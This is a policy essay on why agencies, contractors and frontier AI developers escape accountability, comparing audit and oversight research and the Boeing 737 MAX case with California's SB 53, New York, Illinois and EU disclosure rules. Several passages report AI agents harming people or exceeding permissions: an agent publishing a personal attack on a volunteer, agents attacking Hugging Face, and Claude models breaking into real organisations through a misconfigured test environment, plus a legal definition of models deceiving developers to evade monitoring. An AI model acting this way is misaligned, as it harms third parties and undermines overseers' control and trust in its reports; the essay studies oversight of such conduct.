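The effect of publicity is easier to isolate. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law, began to issue press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared cases just above and just below that cutoff, where the penalties were nearly the same but only employers above it got a press release. After a press release, other workplaces complied better with the law and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that a single press release achieved as much as 210 extra inspections. Nobody had to explain anything in response to a press release, so the result is little evidence about answerability. The press releases also came on top of penalties, so the study doesn't show that publicity alone would have the same effect.

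### From villages and workplaces to AI companies

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that a regulator should ask for a developer's reasons before a release and tell the developer early that the request is coming. It is harder to find reviewers whose views the developer doesn't already know, because few specialists could question a frontier developer and many of them have published their opinions. A regulator could choose the reviewers for each release at random from a varied group, so that the developer would at least have to prepare for several kinds of objection.

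Companies also differ from the people in these experiments because one person can answer for another's decision. The judges in Schillemans's third group expected to defend their own judgement in person. At a large company, one team may decide to skip a test and another, probably including lawyers, may write the explanation months later. The first team might then feel hardly any pressure to think harder. Requiring whoever approves a release to answer questions about it personally would be closer to what Schillemans tested, though it could also make that person more guarded.

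Judging developers by outcomes is hard because disasters are rare. Suppose a careless company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless company has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careful one about 99%. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind should, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 52% confident that it is careful. Smaller incidents and near misses would provide more evidence, if the company reported them. Otherwise, a forum has to ask about process, whatever the laboratory results for complex tasks may suggest.

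Olken's audits show that questions about process can be useful even when they rarely lead to proof of wrongdoing. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is similar to checking whether a village kept its receipts. Judging whether those tests were any good requires a standard that AI researchers are still working out. Olken had to create his own standard by building four short roads to measure how much sand and rock is normally lost during honest construction. Close inspection of one risk could also encourage a company to put less effort into others, much as village officials found jobs for their relatives when auditors were checking the accounts.

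The fear of exposure probably carries over least well to AI developers. Village officials had to live among the people they had cheated, and some would soon need their votes. The executives of a very rich company have less to fear from a public reading of an auditor's report, unless customers, investors or their own staff care about it. The press releases Johnson studied worked by alarming many other employers, most of whom could normally expect little attention from inspectors. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and each presumably already knows that regulators are watching.

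The group is also too small to repeat Olken's experiment with companies in place of villages. A regulator could try something similar inside each company by choosing some of its models at random, announcing in advance that they would receive a full examination, and comparing the safety work on them with the work on the rest. The comparison could mislead, because the company would have a reason to move its most careful people to the chosen models.

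## Why do agencies and contractors so often escape being held to account?

The village meetings in Olken's study could stop the next payment for a road, yet they did not prevent substantial theft. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, describe an accountability deficit as too few demands on people with public power to explain themselves to forums that could sanction them. The villages had a different sort of deficit, because the meetings had the power to sanction but made little use of it.

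Bovens and colleagues found the debate about accountability deficits impressionistic. Critics complained that nobody could hold the executive to account, while officials complained of accountability overload, and few on either side said what standard they were using. Some of the deficits scholars had reported arose because government departments had grown too large for a minister to answer for everything in them. Others involved organisations that mix public and private features. Jonathan Koppell, whose work they cite, studied government-sponsored enterprises, which serve a public purpose but run as businesses. He thought they looked well controlled on paper but had enough resources and influence to control their overseers.

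### Three tests for the same forum

Bovens and colleagues propose three tests for judging accountability by a standard rather than by impressions, each based on a different purpose of accountability. The democratic test is whether elected representatives find out what an organisation is doing and can get it to change course. The constitutional test, which concerns abuse of power, is whether a forum has investigative powers, the capacity to make sense of what it finds, a reason to ask hard questions, and sanctions that deter other potential offenders. The learning test is whether the arrangement makes the organisation better at its job. This requires managers to take the forum seriously enough to prepare for its questions but feel safe enough to admit mistakes.

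An accountability arrangement can meet one standard and fail another. A court that strikes down a law may prevent an abuse of power while overruling the voters' representatives. Heavy sanctions may deter misconduct but also make managers defensive, which hinders learning.

Bovens and colleagues applied the tests to the oversight boards of Dutch agencies that work at arm's length from ministries. Governments in many countries had appointed such boards because they feared that independent agencies would answer to nobody. The Dutch boards were supposed to stand in for the minister, prevent abuses and give managers good advice. They met about once every two months. The researchers studied eight boards and interviewed around 40 people from the boards, the agencies and the ministries.

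| What the boards achieved | Democratic control | Preventing abuse | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Slight | Slight | Yes |
| Discussion | No | No | Yes |
| Consequences | No | Hardly any | Yes |

The boards saw major plans early enough to influence them, and managers valued board members for asking difficult questions. The boards were much less useful to the minister. One board member told the researchers, "I'm not here to help the minister." When an agency and its ministry disagreed, the board tended to side with the agency, and one board advised an underfunded agency to negotiate hard.

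The boards could demand access to an agency's records and buildings, and some could question employees in closed meetings, but they rarely used these powers. In 2004 the Dutch press and parliament discovered that the social security agency UWV had spent what they considered outrageous sums on its new head office, and the agency's director had to leave. The board had approved general guidelines for the move but had not monitored how managers carried them out.

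There is some reason to doubt the good marks for learning, because they depend heavily on what board members and managers said about a relationship both liked. The researchers also admit that the boards' influence was hard to trace. One respondent said the board's advice usually strengthened what the agency was already doing.

An AI company could easily set up something similar. Suppose a panel of outside scientists meets its safety team in confidence every two months. After the company skips its biological weapons test, the panel might help the team design a better one, and the team might speak frankly because nothing it said would reach a regulator. But legislators would learn nothing from these meetings, and the panel could do little if an executive had overruled the team. The company could truthfully call the panel valuable, but the panel would not be much of a check on the company's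 power.

Bovens and colleagues do not rank the tests, because the ranking depends on the assessor's values. The democratic test fits a private company imperfectly, since voters never gave the company a task. Legislators still need to know enough about AI companies, though, to decide what the law should be. The constitutional test matters most if a company's decisions could cause severe and irreversible harm, because learning from the mistake would come too late.

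### Forums that do not ask

Much research on accountability starts from principal-agent theory, which predicts that the agent will hide things and the principal will try to find them out. Schillemans and Busuioc (2014), in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on agents that drift from their task. The problem is often *forum drift*, when a forum fails to use its powers to question and punish.

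Some agencies are more open than the theory suggests. *Why do public agencies seek accountability?* (2023) points to municipalities, social service providers, and national and supranational agencies that have voluntarily adopted practices to make themselves more accountable. Doing so can serve their own interests, because an agency that explains itself can gain allies and a reputation for competence. When the explanation is voluntary, the agency can also choose which of its activities to explain.

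The Dutch boards are a good example of forum drift because they had strong investigative powers and did not use them. The superiors in Brandsma's study are another, because they seldom asked their civil servants about their work in Brussels.

Papadopoulos (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, calls forums such as parliaments "paper tigers" when they have considerable formal powers but are unable or unwilling to monitor anyone. Monitoring takes time and expertise, so a parliamentary committee with two researchers cannot do much with ten thousand pages of test results.

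A forum's unwillingness to ask questions is more puzzling, but its members often have little to gain from asking. An official who spends a month examining an agency and finds nothing wrong seems to have wasted that time. If the official does find something, the minister has a scandal to deal with, and opponents will want to know why nobody noticed it earlier. Board members who enjoy being trusted advisers may lose that trust if they ask for evidence.

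A forum can also have a good reason to stay quiet. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways the US Congress could oversee agencies. It could inspect them routinely, like a police patrol, or wait for affected people to complain, like a fire brigade waiting for an alarm. They argued that waiting is often the better use of legislators' time. Dutch ministries treated the oversight boards as such an alarm. One official said the ministry would take a negative statement from a board very seriously, because the agency would have done everything to prevent it. But this method works only if somebody is looking for problems, and the UWV board was not.

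The public can find it hard to tell forum drift from sensible restraint. Unless regulators have to publish their reasons, one that closes a file because it finds the company's explanation convincing may look the same as one that never opened the file. Journalists can sometimes make up for a passive regulator. Papadopoulos notes that the media have no formal power to sanction, but can ruin reputations and provoke a reaction from forums that do.

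### What it costs to penalise a contractor

The Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab's *How Cities Can Improve Procurement* reports that American cities often renew contracts at the last minute without considering how the supplier performed. Contract management consists largely of processing invoices, and officials rarely challenge suppliers to do better. This happens even though contractors seem easier to hold to account than agencies, because a contract can state what the supplier has to do and what it will lose if it doesn't, and the government buying the service has an obvious right to ask questions.

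Girth (2014), in *A Closer Look at Contract Accountability*, surveyed local government managers across the United States, and interviewed some before and after the survey, to find out what determines whether they penalise contractors for unsatisfactory work. The managers had powerful sanctions available, but the burden of imposing them, reluctance to use their discretion, and their organisation's dependence on the contractor held them back.

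A hypothetical example shows how these obstacles add up. A city's contract allows a manager to deduct $20,000 from a bus company's fee for a month of bad service. Collecting the evidence and replying to the company's lawyers would take $8,000 worth of staff time. The company also has a 2% chance of quitting in response, and replacing it at short notice would cost $1 million, which adds an expected cost of $20,000. Enforcing the contract would therefore cost an expected $28,000 to recover $20,000. It would still be worthwhile if it improved later service by more than $8,000, but the manager has to do the work now and can't be sure of the improvement. If several other companies could take over the route cheaply, the deduction alone would cover the cost of enforcement.

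A larger penalty might not solve the problem, because the company might fight harder or be more likely to leave. A penalty that is easy to impose, such as an automatic deduction for each late bus, could work better than a heavy one that requires a hearing. Automatic deductions also depend less on a manager's willingness to use discretion. They suit buses better than AI safety, though, because lateness is more clear-cut than safety.

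Girth's later study, *Incentives in Third‐Party Governance*, finds that managers also motivate contractors informally, and that these incentives can be as effective as those written into the contract. So a manager who never imposes a formal penalty may still be pressing the contractor to perform. But informal pressure leaves little for outsiders to examine, and it too depends on the contractor wanting to keep the manager's goodwill.

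Governments do sometimes hold contractors to account. Romzek and Johnston (2005), in *State social services contracting*, studied five contracts in Kansas for welfare, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and foster care and adoption. They judged that the state had achieved moderate to high levels of accountability. It did especially well at specifying what it was buying and at choosing suitable ways to hold each contractor to account. Both steps come before anyone considers a penalty, but a manager who can't say what good performance would have been will find it difficult to prove that a contractor fell short.

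A government can specify only so much in advance. In *Effective contract implementation and management*, an earlier study of contracts for services to elderly people, Romzek and Johnston (2002) observed that complex social services often bring unforeseen challenges for both the state and its contractors. The problem is severe for a government that buys or regulates frontier AI, because neither the government nor the developer might know what a model can do until someone has tested it.

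### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The US regulator that had approved the aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on Boeing for information and for much of the work of checking that information.

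US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the company pays and manages them. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Delegation was attractive because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA did.

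The FAA lacked important information about MCAS. Boeing originally designed the system to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system would also work at low speeds, but it did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. According to the Inspector General, some FAA flight test staff knew about the new version, but key certification engineers did not.

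According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, also from 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none of them told the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

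These gaps in information weakened the discussion that followed. The FAA was entitled to ask how MCAS would behave if a sensor failed, but its engineers had little reason to press the question because they thought MCAS could barely move the tail.

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for what the FAA did after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many other authorities had already acted. Officials may have believed that the warning to pilots would be enough for a few months. But the FAA already had the estimate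 and the power to act on it, so this part of the case comes closest to forum drift.

Prosecutors sanctioned Boeing later. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading FAA officials about MCAS. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors punished Boeing for giving false answers to a forum, as Lindberg's fifth condition requires, and not for the decision to let one sensor control the system. In 2024 they concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, but the government later made a new deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the case at the government's request in November 2025.

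It is hard to say how much the country's dependence on Boeing influenced any of this. The FAA could ground an aircraft model, but airlines could not quickly replace hundreds of planes, and only one other company makes large airliners in comparable numbers. A prosecutor or regulator in that position has to consider who else a severe sanction would hurt.

### Which causes apply to frontier developers?

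*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) identifies 20 conditions that make it impossible to hold anyone accountable for an AI system, based on a review of 15 papers and a reanalysis of 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals. It reports 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent.

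Frontier developers cannot escape accountability in quite this way, because everyone knows which company trained a leading model. A developer can still blame a customer who used the model badly, and the problem of many hands remains inside the company. But a regulator asking about the skipped biological weapons test would at least know which company to contact.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their interviews that the critical bottleneck is enforcing consequences. This fits the experience of Girth's managers, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers state the conclusion in one sentence, and they did not design the interviews to investigate why accountability fails. They assigned 38 interview passages to unclear or conflicting rules, more than to any other condition, and 21 to the impossibility of sanctioning an actor. Many of those 21, such as one engineering manager's observation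 that nobody can put an algorithm in jail, concern the AI system itself, so they provide little evidence about frontier developers.

Dependence on frontier developers for information looks like a more serious obstacle to holding them to account than any legal inability to punish them. One interviewee said that a company's uses of AI are almost a trade secret, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that commercial secrecy actively keeps AI systems opaque. An AI regulator could easily be in a weaker position than the FAA was. The FAA had long-established categories for how dangerous a failure is, and nobody could sell the MAX to American airlines without its approval. The Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf had formal duties to it, even if some failed to carry them out. The safety staff who test a frontier model may have no such duties to anyone outside the company.

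A government's dependence on a developer could also become a serious obstacle to penalising it. If departments use the developer's models every day, an official who wants to impose a penalty may have to argue with colleagues who need the models to keep working. The problem is worst when the only available sanction is to withdraw a model, because that interrupts the service and a fine does not. Switching is also harder because there are few leading developers.

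Other conditions on the list apply less well to frontier developers. Some interviewees had met practitioners who were unaware of the standards for their work, and one thought start-ups could ignore accountability because large companies get most of the market's attention. Frontier developers get plenty of attention and have lawyers to read the rules, but their size creates a different difficulty because they write rules for themselves. Another interviewee doubted that anyone could rely on platforms' own rules to hold them to account, and a safety framework has the same weakness unless an outside forum can enforce it.

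Forum drift is harder to assess, because regulators have had little time to show whether they will use their powers over frontier developers. California's response after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an early test. A regulator with only a few companies to watch can give each one far more attention than Olken's auditors could give a village. But it may also get to know the companies' staff well and, like the Dutch boards, prefer a friendly conversation to an inspection.

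A legislature could make this kind of drift easier to see by requiring the regulator to explain its own actions. After each reported incident, the regulator might have to publish, within a fixed time, what it asked the company, whether it received an answer, and why it did or did not take further action. It could withhold dangerous technical details and still show that it had begun looking into the incident.

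## To whom must frontier AI developers answer, and what must they disclose?

Frontier developers give some account of their safety work to regulators, government testers, directors, customers and the public. Most of these groups receive a document or nothing at all, and few can require an answer when the document leaves something out. If a company skipped its test for biological weapons risks today, outsiders' chances of finding out and being able to demand the reasons would depend on their legal rights.

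### The forums in December 2026

| Forum | What the developer must tell it | May it ask follow-up questions? | Public, confidential or voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from models used internally | The state's AI law gives it no express power to | Confidential |
| California's attorney general | Nothing routinely, but staff may report concerns | Yes, when investigating or suing | Confidential until a lawsuit |
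| New York's DIGIT office and attorney general | From January 2027, registration details and critical safety incidents | The attorney general can, when investigating | Incident reports are confidential |
| Illinois's authorities | From January 2027, critical safety incidents | Independent auditors will examine developers from 2028 | Partly public |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents; technical documentation on request; frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the code of practice | Yes, and it can test the model | Mostly confidential |
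| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What the developer agrees to share | If the developer agrees | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | What the developer agrees to share | If the developer agrees | Voluntary |
| Legislatures | Nothing routinely | Yes, but usually only a committee can compel an answer | Voluntary without a subpoena |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Yes, under oath | Partly public |
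| Company boards | Whatever directors request | Yes | Confidential |
| Investors | What contracts and securities law require | Large investors often can | Partly public |
| Government customers | What the contract requires | If the contract allows it | Usually confidential |
| Staff | In California, their rights as whistleblowers and progress on concerns they raise | They can ask, but have no general right to an answer | Internal |
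| The public | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | No right to a reply | Public |

Directors have the best access of anyone on this list, because they can ask executives for any document, including the messages about a skipped test. But they owe their duties to the company and may come to see themselves as its advisers, as the Dutch oversight boards did. Investors can also bargain for information, although they will mostly want to know about risks to their money. A government department that buys a model can include a right to ask questions in the contract, but an official who needs the model to keep working may not want to exercise that right.

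Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify, but only after somebody sues. A private plaintiff normally has to show an injury.

The American and British government institutes test models by agreement with the developers. They may learn more about a model than a state regulator does, and they sometimes publish information the developer has not. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during one of its security tests. But a developer that disliked the institutes' questions could stop cooperating.

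### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

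A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must explain how it takes account of recognised standards and when it will update the framework, and it must review the framework at least once a year.

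SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each of these subjects but sets no minimum standard for the approach, so the company writes the rules it must follow. A company that promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test on every new model breaks the law if it skips one, but a company that promises only to "assess biological risks as appropriate" may not. A company can also remove a promise. It must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

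Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must include facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps taken to follow their framework. A reader could compare the report with the framework and notice that a promised test was missing. The report must also include a way to contact the developer, but the developer has no duty to reply.

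SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The ban matters because the rest of the system depends on companies describing themselves accurately. A company that published results for a test it never ran would break the law, but it would be harder to accuse one that truthfully summarised nine tests and left out a tenth, unless the omission made the report misleading.

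Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The act does not say that Cal OES may ask to see this text, so the office may have to rely on the company's claim that a redaction conceals dangerous information, such as how to make a toxin, rather than an embarrassing result.

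### What California receives in confidence

A critical safety incident, which any frontier developer must report to Cal OES, is one of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
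- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

The definition depends on what counts as a *catastrophic risk*. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The act excludes risks from information that is already publicly available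 in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The thresholds for a critical safety incident are high. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer need not report the theft as one, even though the thieves could misuse the model for years. Only the item on deception clearly covers a warning sign that has not yet harmed anyone. It is less clear when a catastrophic risk has "materialised". More than 50 deaths would surely be enough, but one could argue that smaller harm from a model that evaded control should also count. California treated the attack on Hugging Face as not reportable. A skipped test is not a critical safety incident on any reading.

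The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the report form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. It could complete the form in a few sentences. It may send an amended report if it learns more, but the act does not require one.

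Large developers also owe Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are the act's main source of information about models the public cannot use, since a company does not have to publish a transparency report about a model it never releases. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were instances of an unreleased research model.

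The company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. If it makes none in a quarter, its summary might be empty, although its framework must say how it assesses internal use, and it must follow that framework. Cal OES would need to notice the gap and consider it important.

Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through Cal OES's submissions page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law.

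From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies build frontier models that almost any detail could identify the one involved, and the office may therefore leave out most details. Legislators could learn, for example, that two incidents occurred but not what went wrong in either.

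### Staff as a check on the company's account

Almost everything in these reports comes from the company that the forum is supposed to check. Employees may be the only people who can contradict the company, so SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures and from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does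 not include journalists, outside evaluators or Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the incident reports that an employee might want to correct.

Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, unless the report accuses them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Courts can order temporary relief before the case ends.

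*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" seems about right for only some employees. If the engineer in charge of the biological weapons test told the attorney general that the company had broken its framework, SB 53 would protect that engineer well. SB 53 probably doesn't cover a product manager who read the messages about the release date, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect the manager for reporting a suspected violation of a statute to a government agency.

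But if the company had deleted the promise of a test from its framework before the release, there might be no violation to report. The engineer could still rely on the provision about dangers to the public if the danger was specific and substantial enough. The product manager would have much less protection. The staff of an outside contractor that ran the company's tests would not be covered employees either, however much they knew.

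### What differs in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. The most obvious difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. A shorter deadline gets a regulator involved while evidence is fresh, but the company may not yet know much about what happened.

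Large developers must also register with New York. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* describes two forums. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, handles registration and will oversee incident reporting. The other is an enforcement unit that the attorney general announced on 17 November. A specialised office is more likely to understand a technical report than an emergency service with many other jobs. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, as California does.

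Confidentiality can also keep information from other regulators. Narayan suggests that New York could share confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can compare what a company published with its internal records, which a reader of its website cannot do. Olken's village auditors could also check records, but the government sent them. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending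 it.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the developers.

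A code of practice fills in the details for companies that sign it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025. Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that covers its intended behaviour, the risk assessment and why the company considers the risks acceptable. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can therefore be reportable even if nobody is injured, which is not the case under most of California's definition.

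A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the act, which gives regulators much stronger powers to question developers than SB 53 does. The AI Office can require a developer to supply documents and any other information the office needs to assess compliance. If this is not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the model's source code. A company risks a fine just for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

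The European public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The act also focuses mainly on models that companies place on the European market, so a research model that never leaves the company may fall outside it.

### Who can check the account?

Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that a model gave novices no significant help with a biological weapons task. A specialist would want to know how many novices took part, how long they had, and whether they used the released model or an earlier version with its refusals intact. In California, the specialist can send these questions to the developer's contact address. Cal OES can send them too, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand a reply. The AI Office can demand a reply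 and then run its own test.

California's attorney general is better able to investigate than Cal OES. The state's Government Code lets department heads subpoena documents and witnesses when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction, and attorneys general regularly use this power. It is less clear whether Cal OES could use it to follow up an AI incident report. But an attorney general normally needs some reason to open an investigation, and a brief, confident report may not provide one. The case could then depend on a whistleblower.

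Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the act in *Trust but Verify*, their guide to implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which premature rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. The act relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. According to the guide, it also empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim.

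The act sets out disclosure requirements in detail but hardly mentions verification. Cal OES has to "review" incident reports, but it could meet that requirement just by reading them. Singer and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, since they also write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. They treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as an important early choice, rightly, because a specific promise gives outsiders something to check even if they have no power to ask questions. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show that companies and their regulators recruit from the same small group of specialists, though they don't discredit the report.

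*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report comparing the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing a detailed testing standard into a statute, but a weaker one against letting regulators ask questions, because a regulator could ask about a new kind of test the week after researchers invented it.

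California may soon go further. The governor has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November, adds recommendations that are not yet law. They include baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies, wider incident reporting, and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Independent testing would address the lack of verification most directly, provided that the testers could also see the company's records, because a test of the finished model does not reveal why somebody skipped an earlier test.

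An exchange between Anthropic and members of the US Congress shows how many questions can remain after a company publishes an account of an incident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models apparently believed the internet was simulated.

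Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress then sent Anthropic 17 questions (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). The evidence for that explanation seemed to come from the models' written reasoning, and the members asked whether the company had checked it by any other method. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They also asked how often models used internally had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and requested the logs.

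Anthropic replied by the deadline of 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" because Anthropic had not released the logs, had not said how often internal models had exceeded their permissions, and had given little information about the results of its follow-up experiments. The letter gives one side of the dispute. Anthropic had agreed to an outside review of the incidents, and there can be good reasons not to publish logs of successful break-ins. But the members could not determine whether Anthropic's reasons were good. As individual members, they could only set another deadline, because they lacked a congressional committee's power to issue a subpoena.

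The questions were far more searching than those on Cal OES's incident form. The office could have started with the same questions if it had wanted to examine these incidents.

### Which incidents should reach a regulator?

Singer and colleagues also list the triage of incident information among the choices that could shape California's approach for years. Triage means deciding which events deserve a full investigation, which deserve a quick look, and which need not be reported outside the company. SB 53 leaves most of these decisions to the developer, who has to judge whether an event meets the definition before Cal OES knows it happened.

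Anthropic's first review for break-ins covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three incidents it disclosed in July. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

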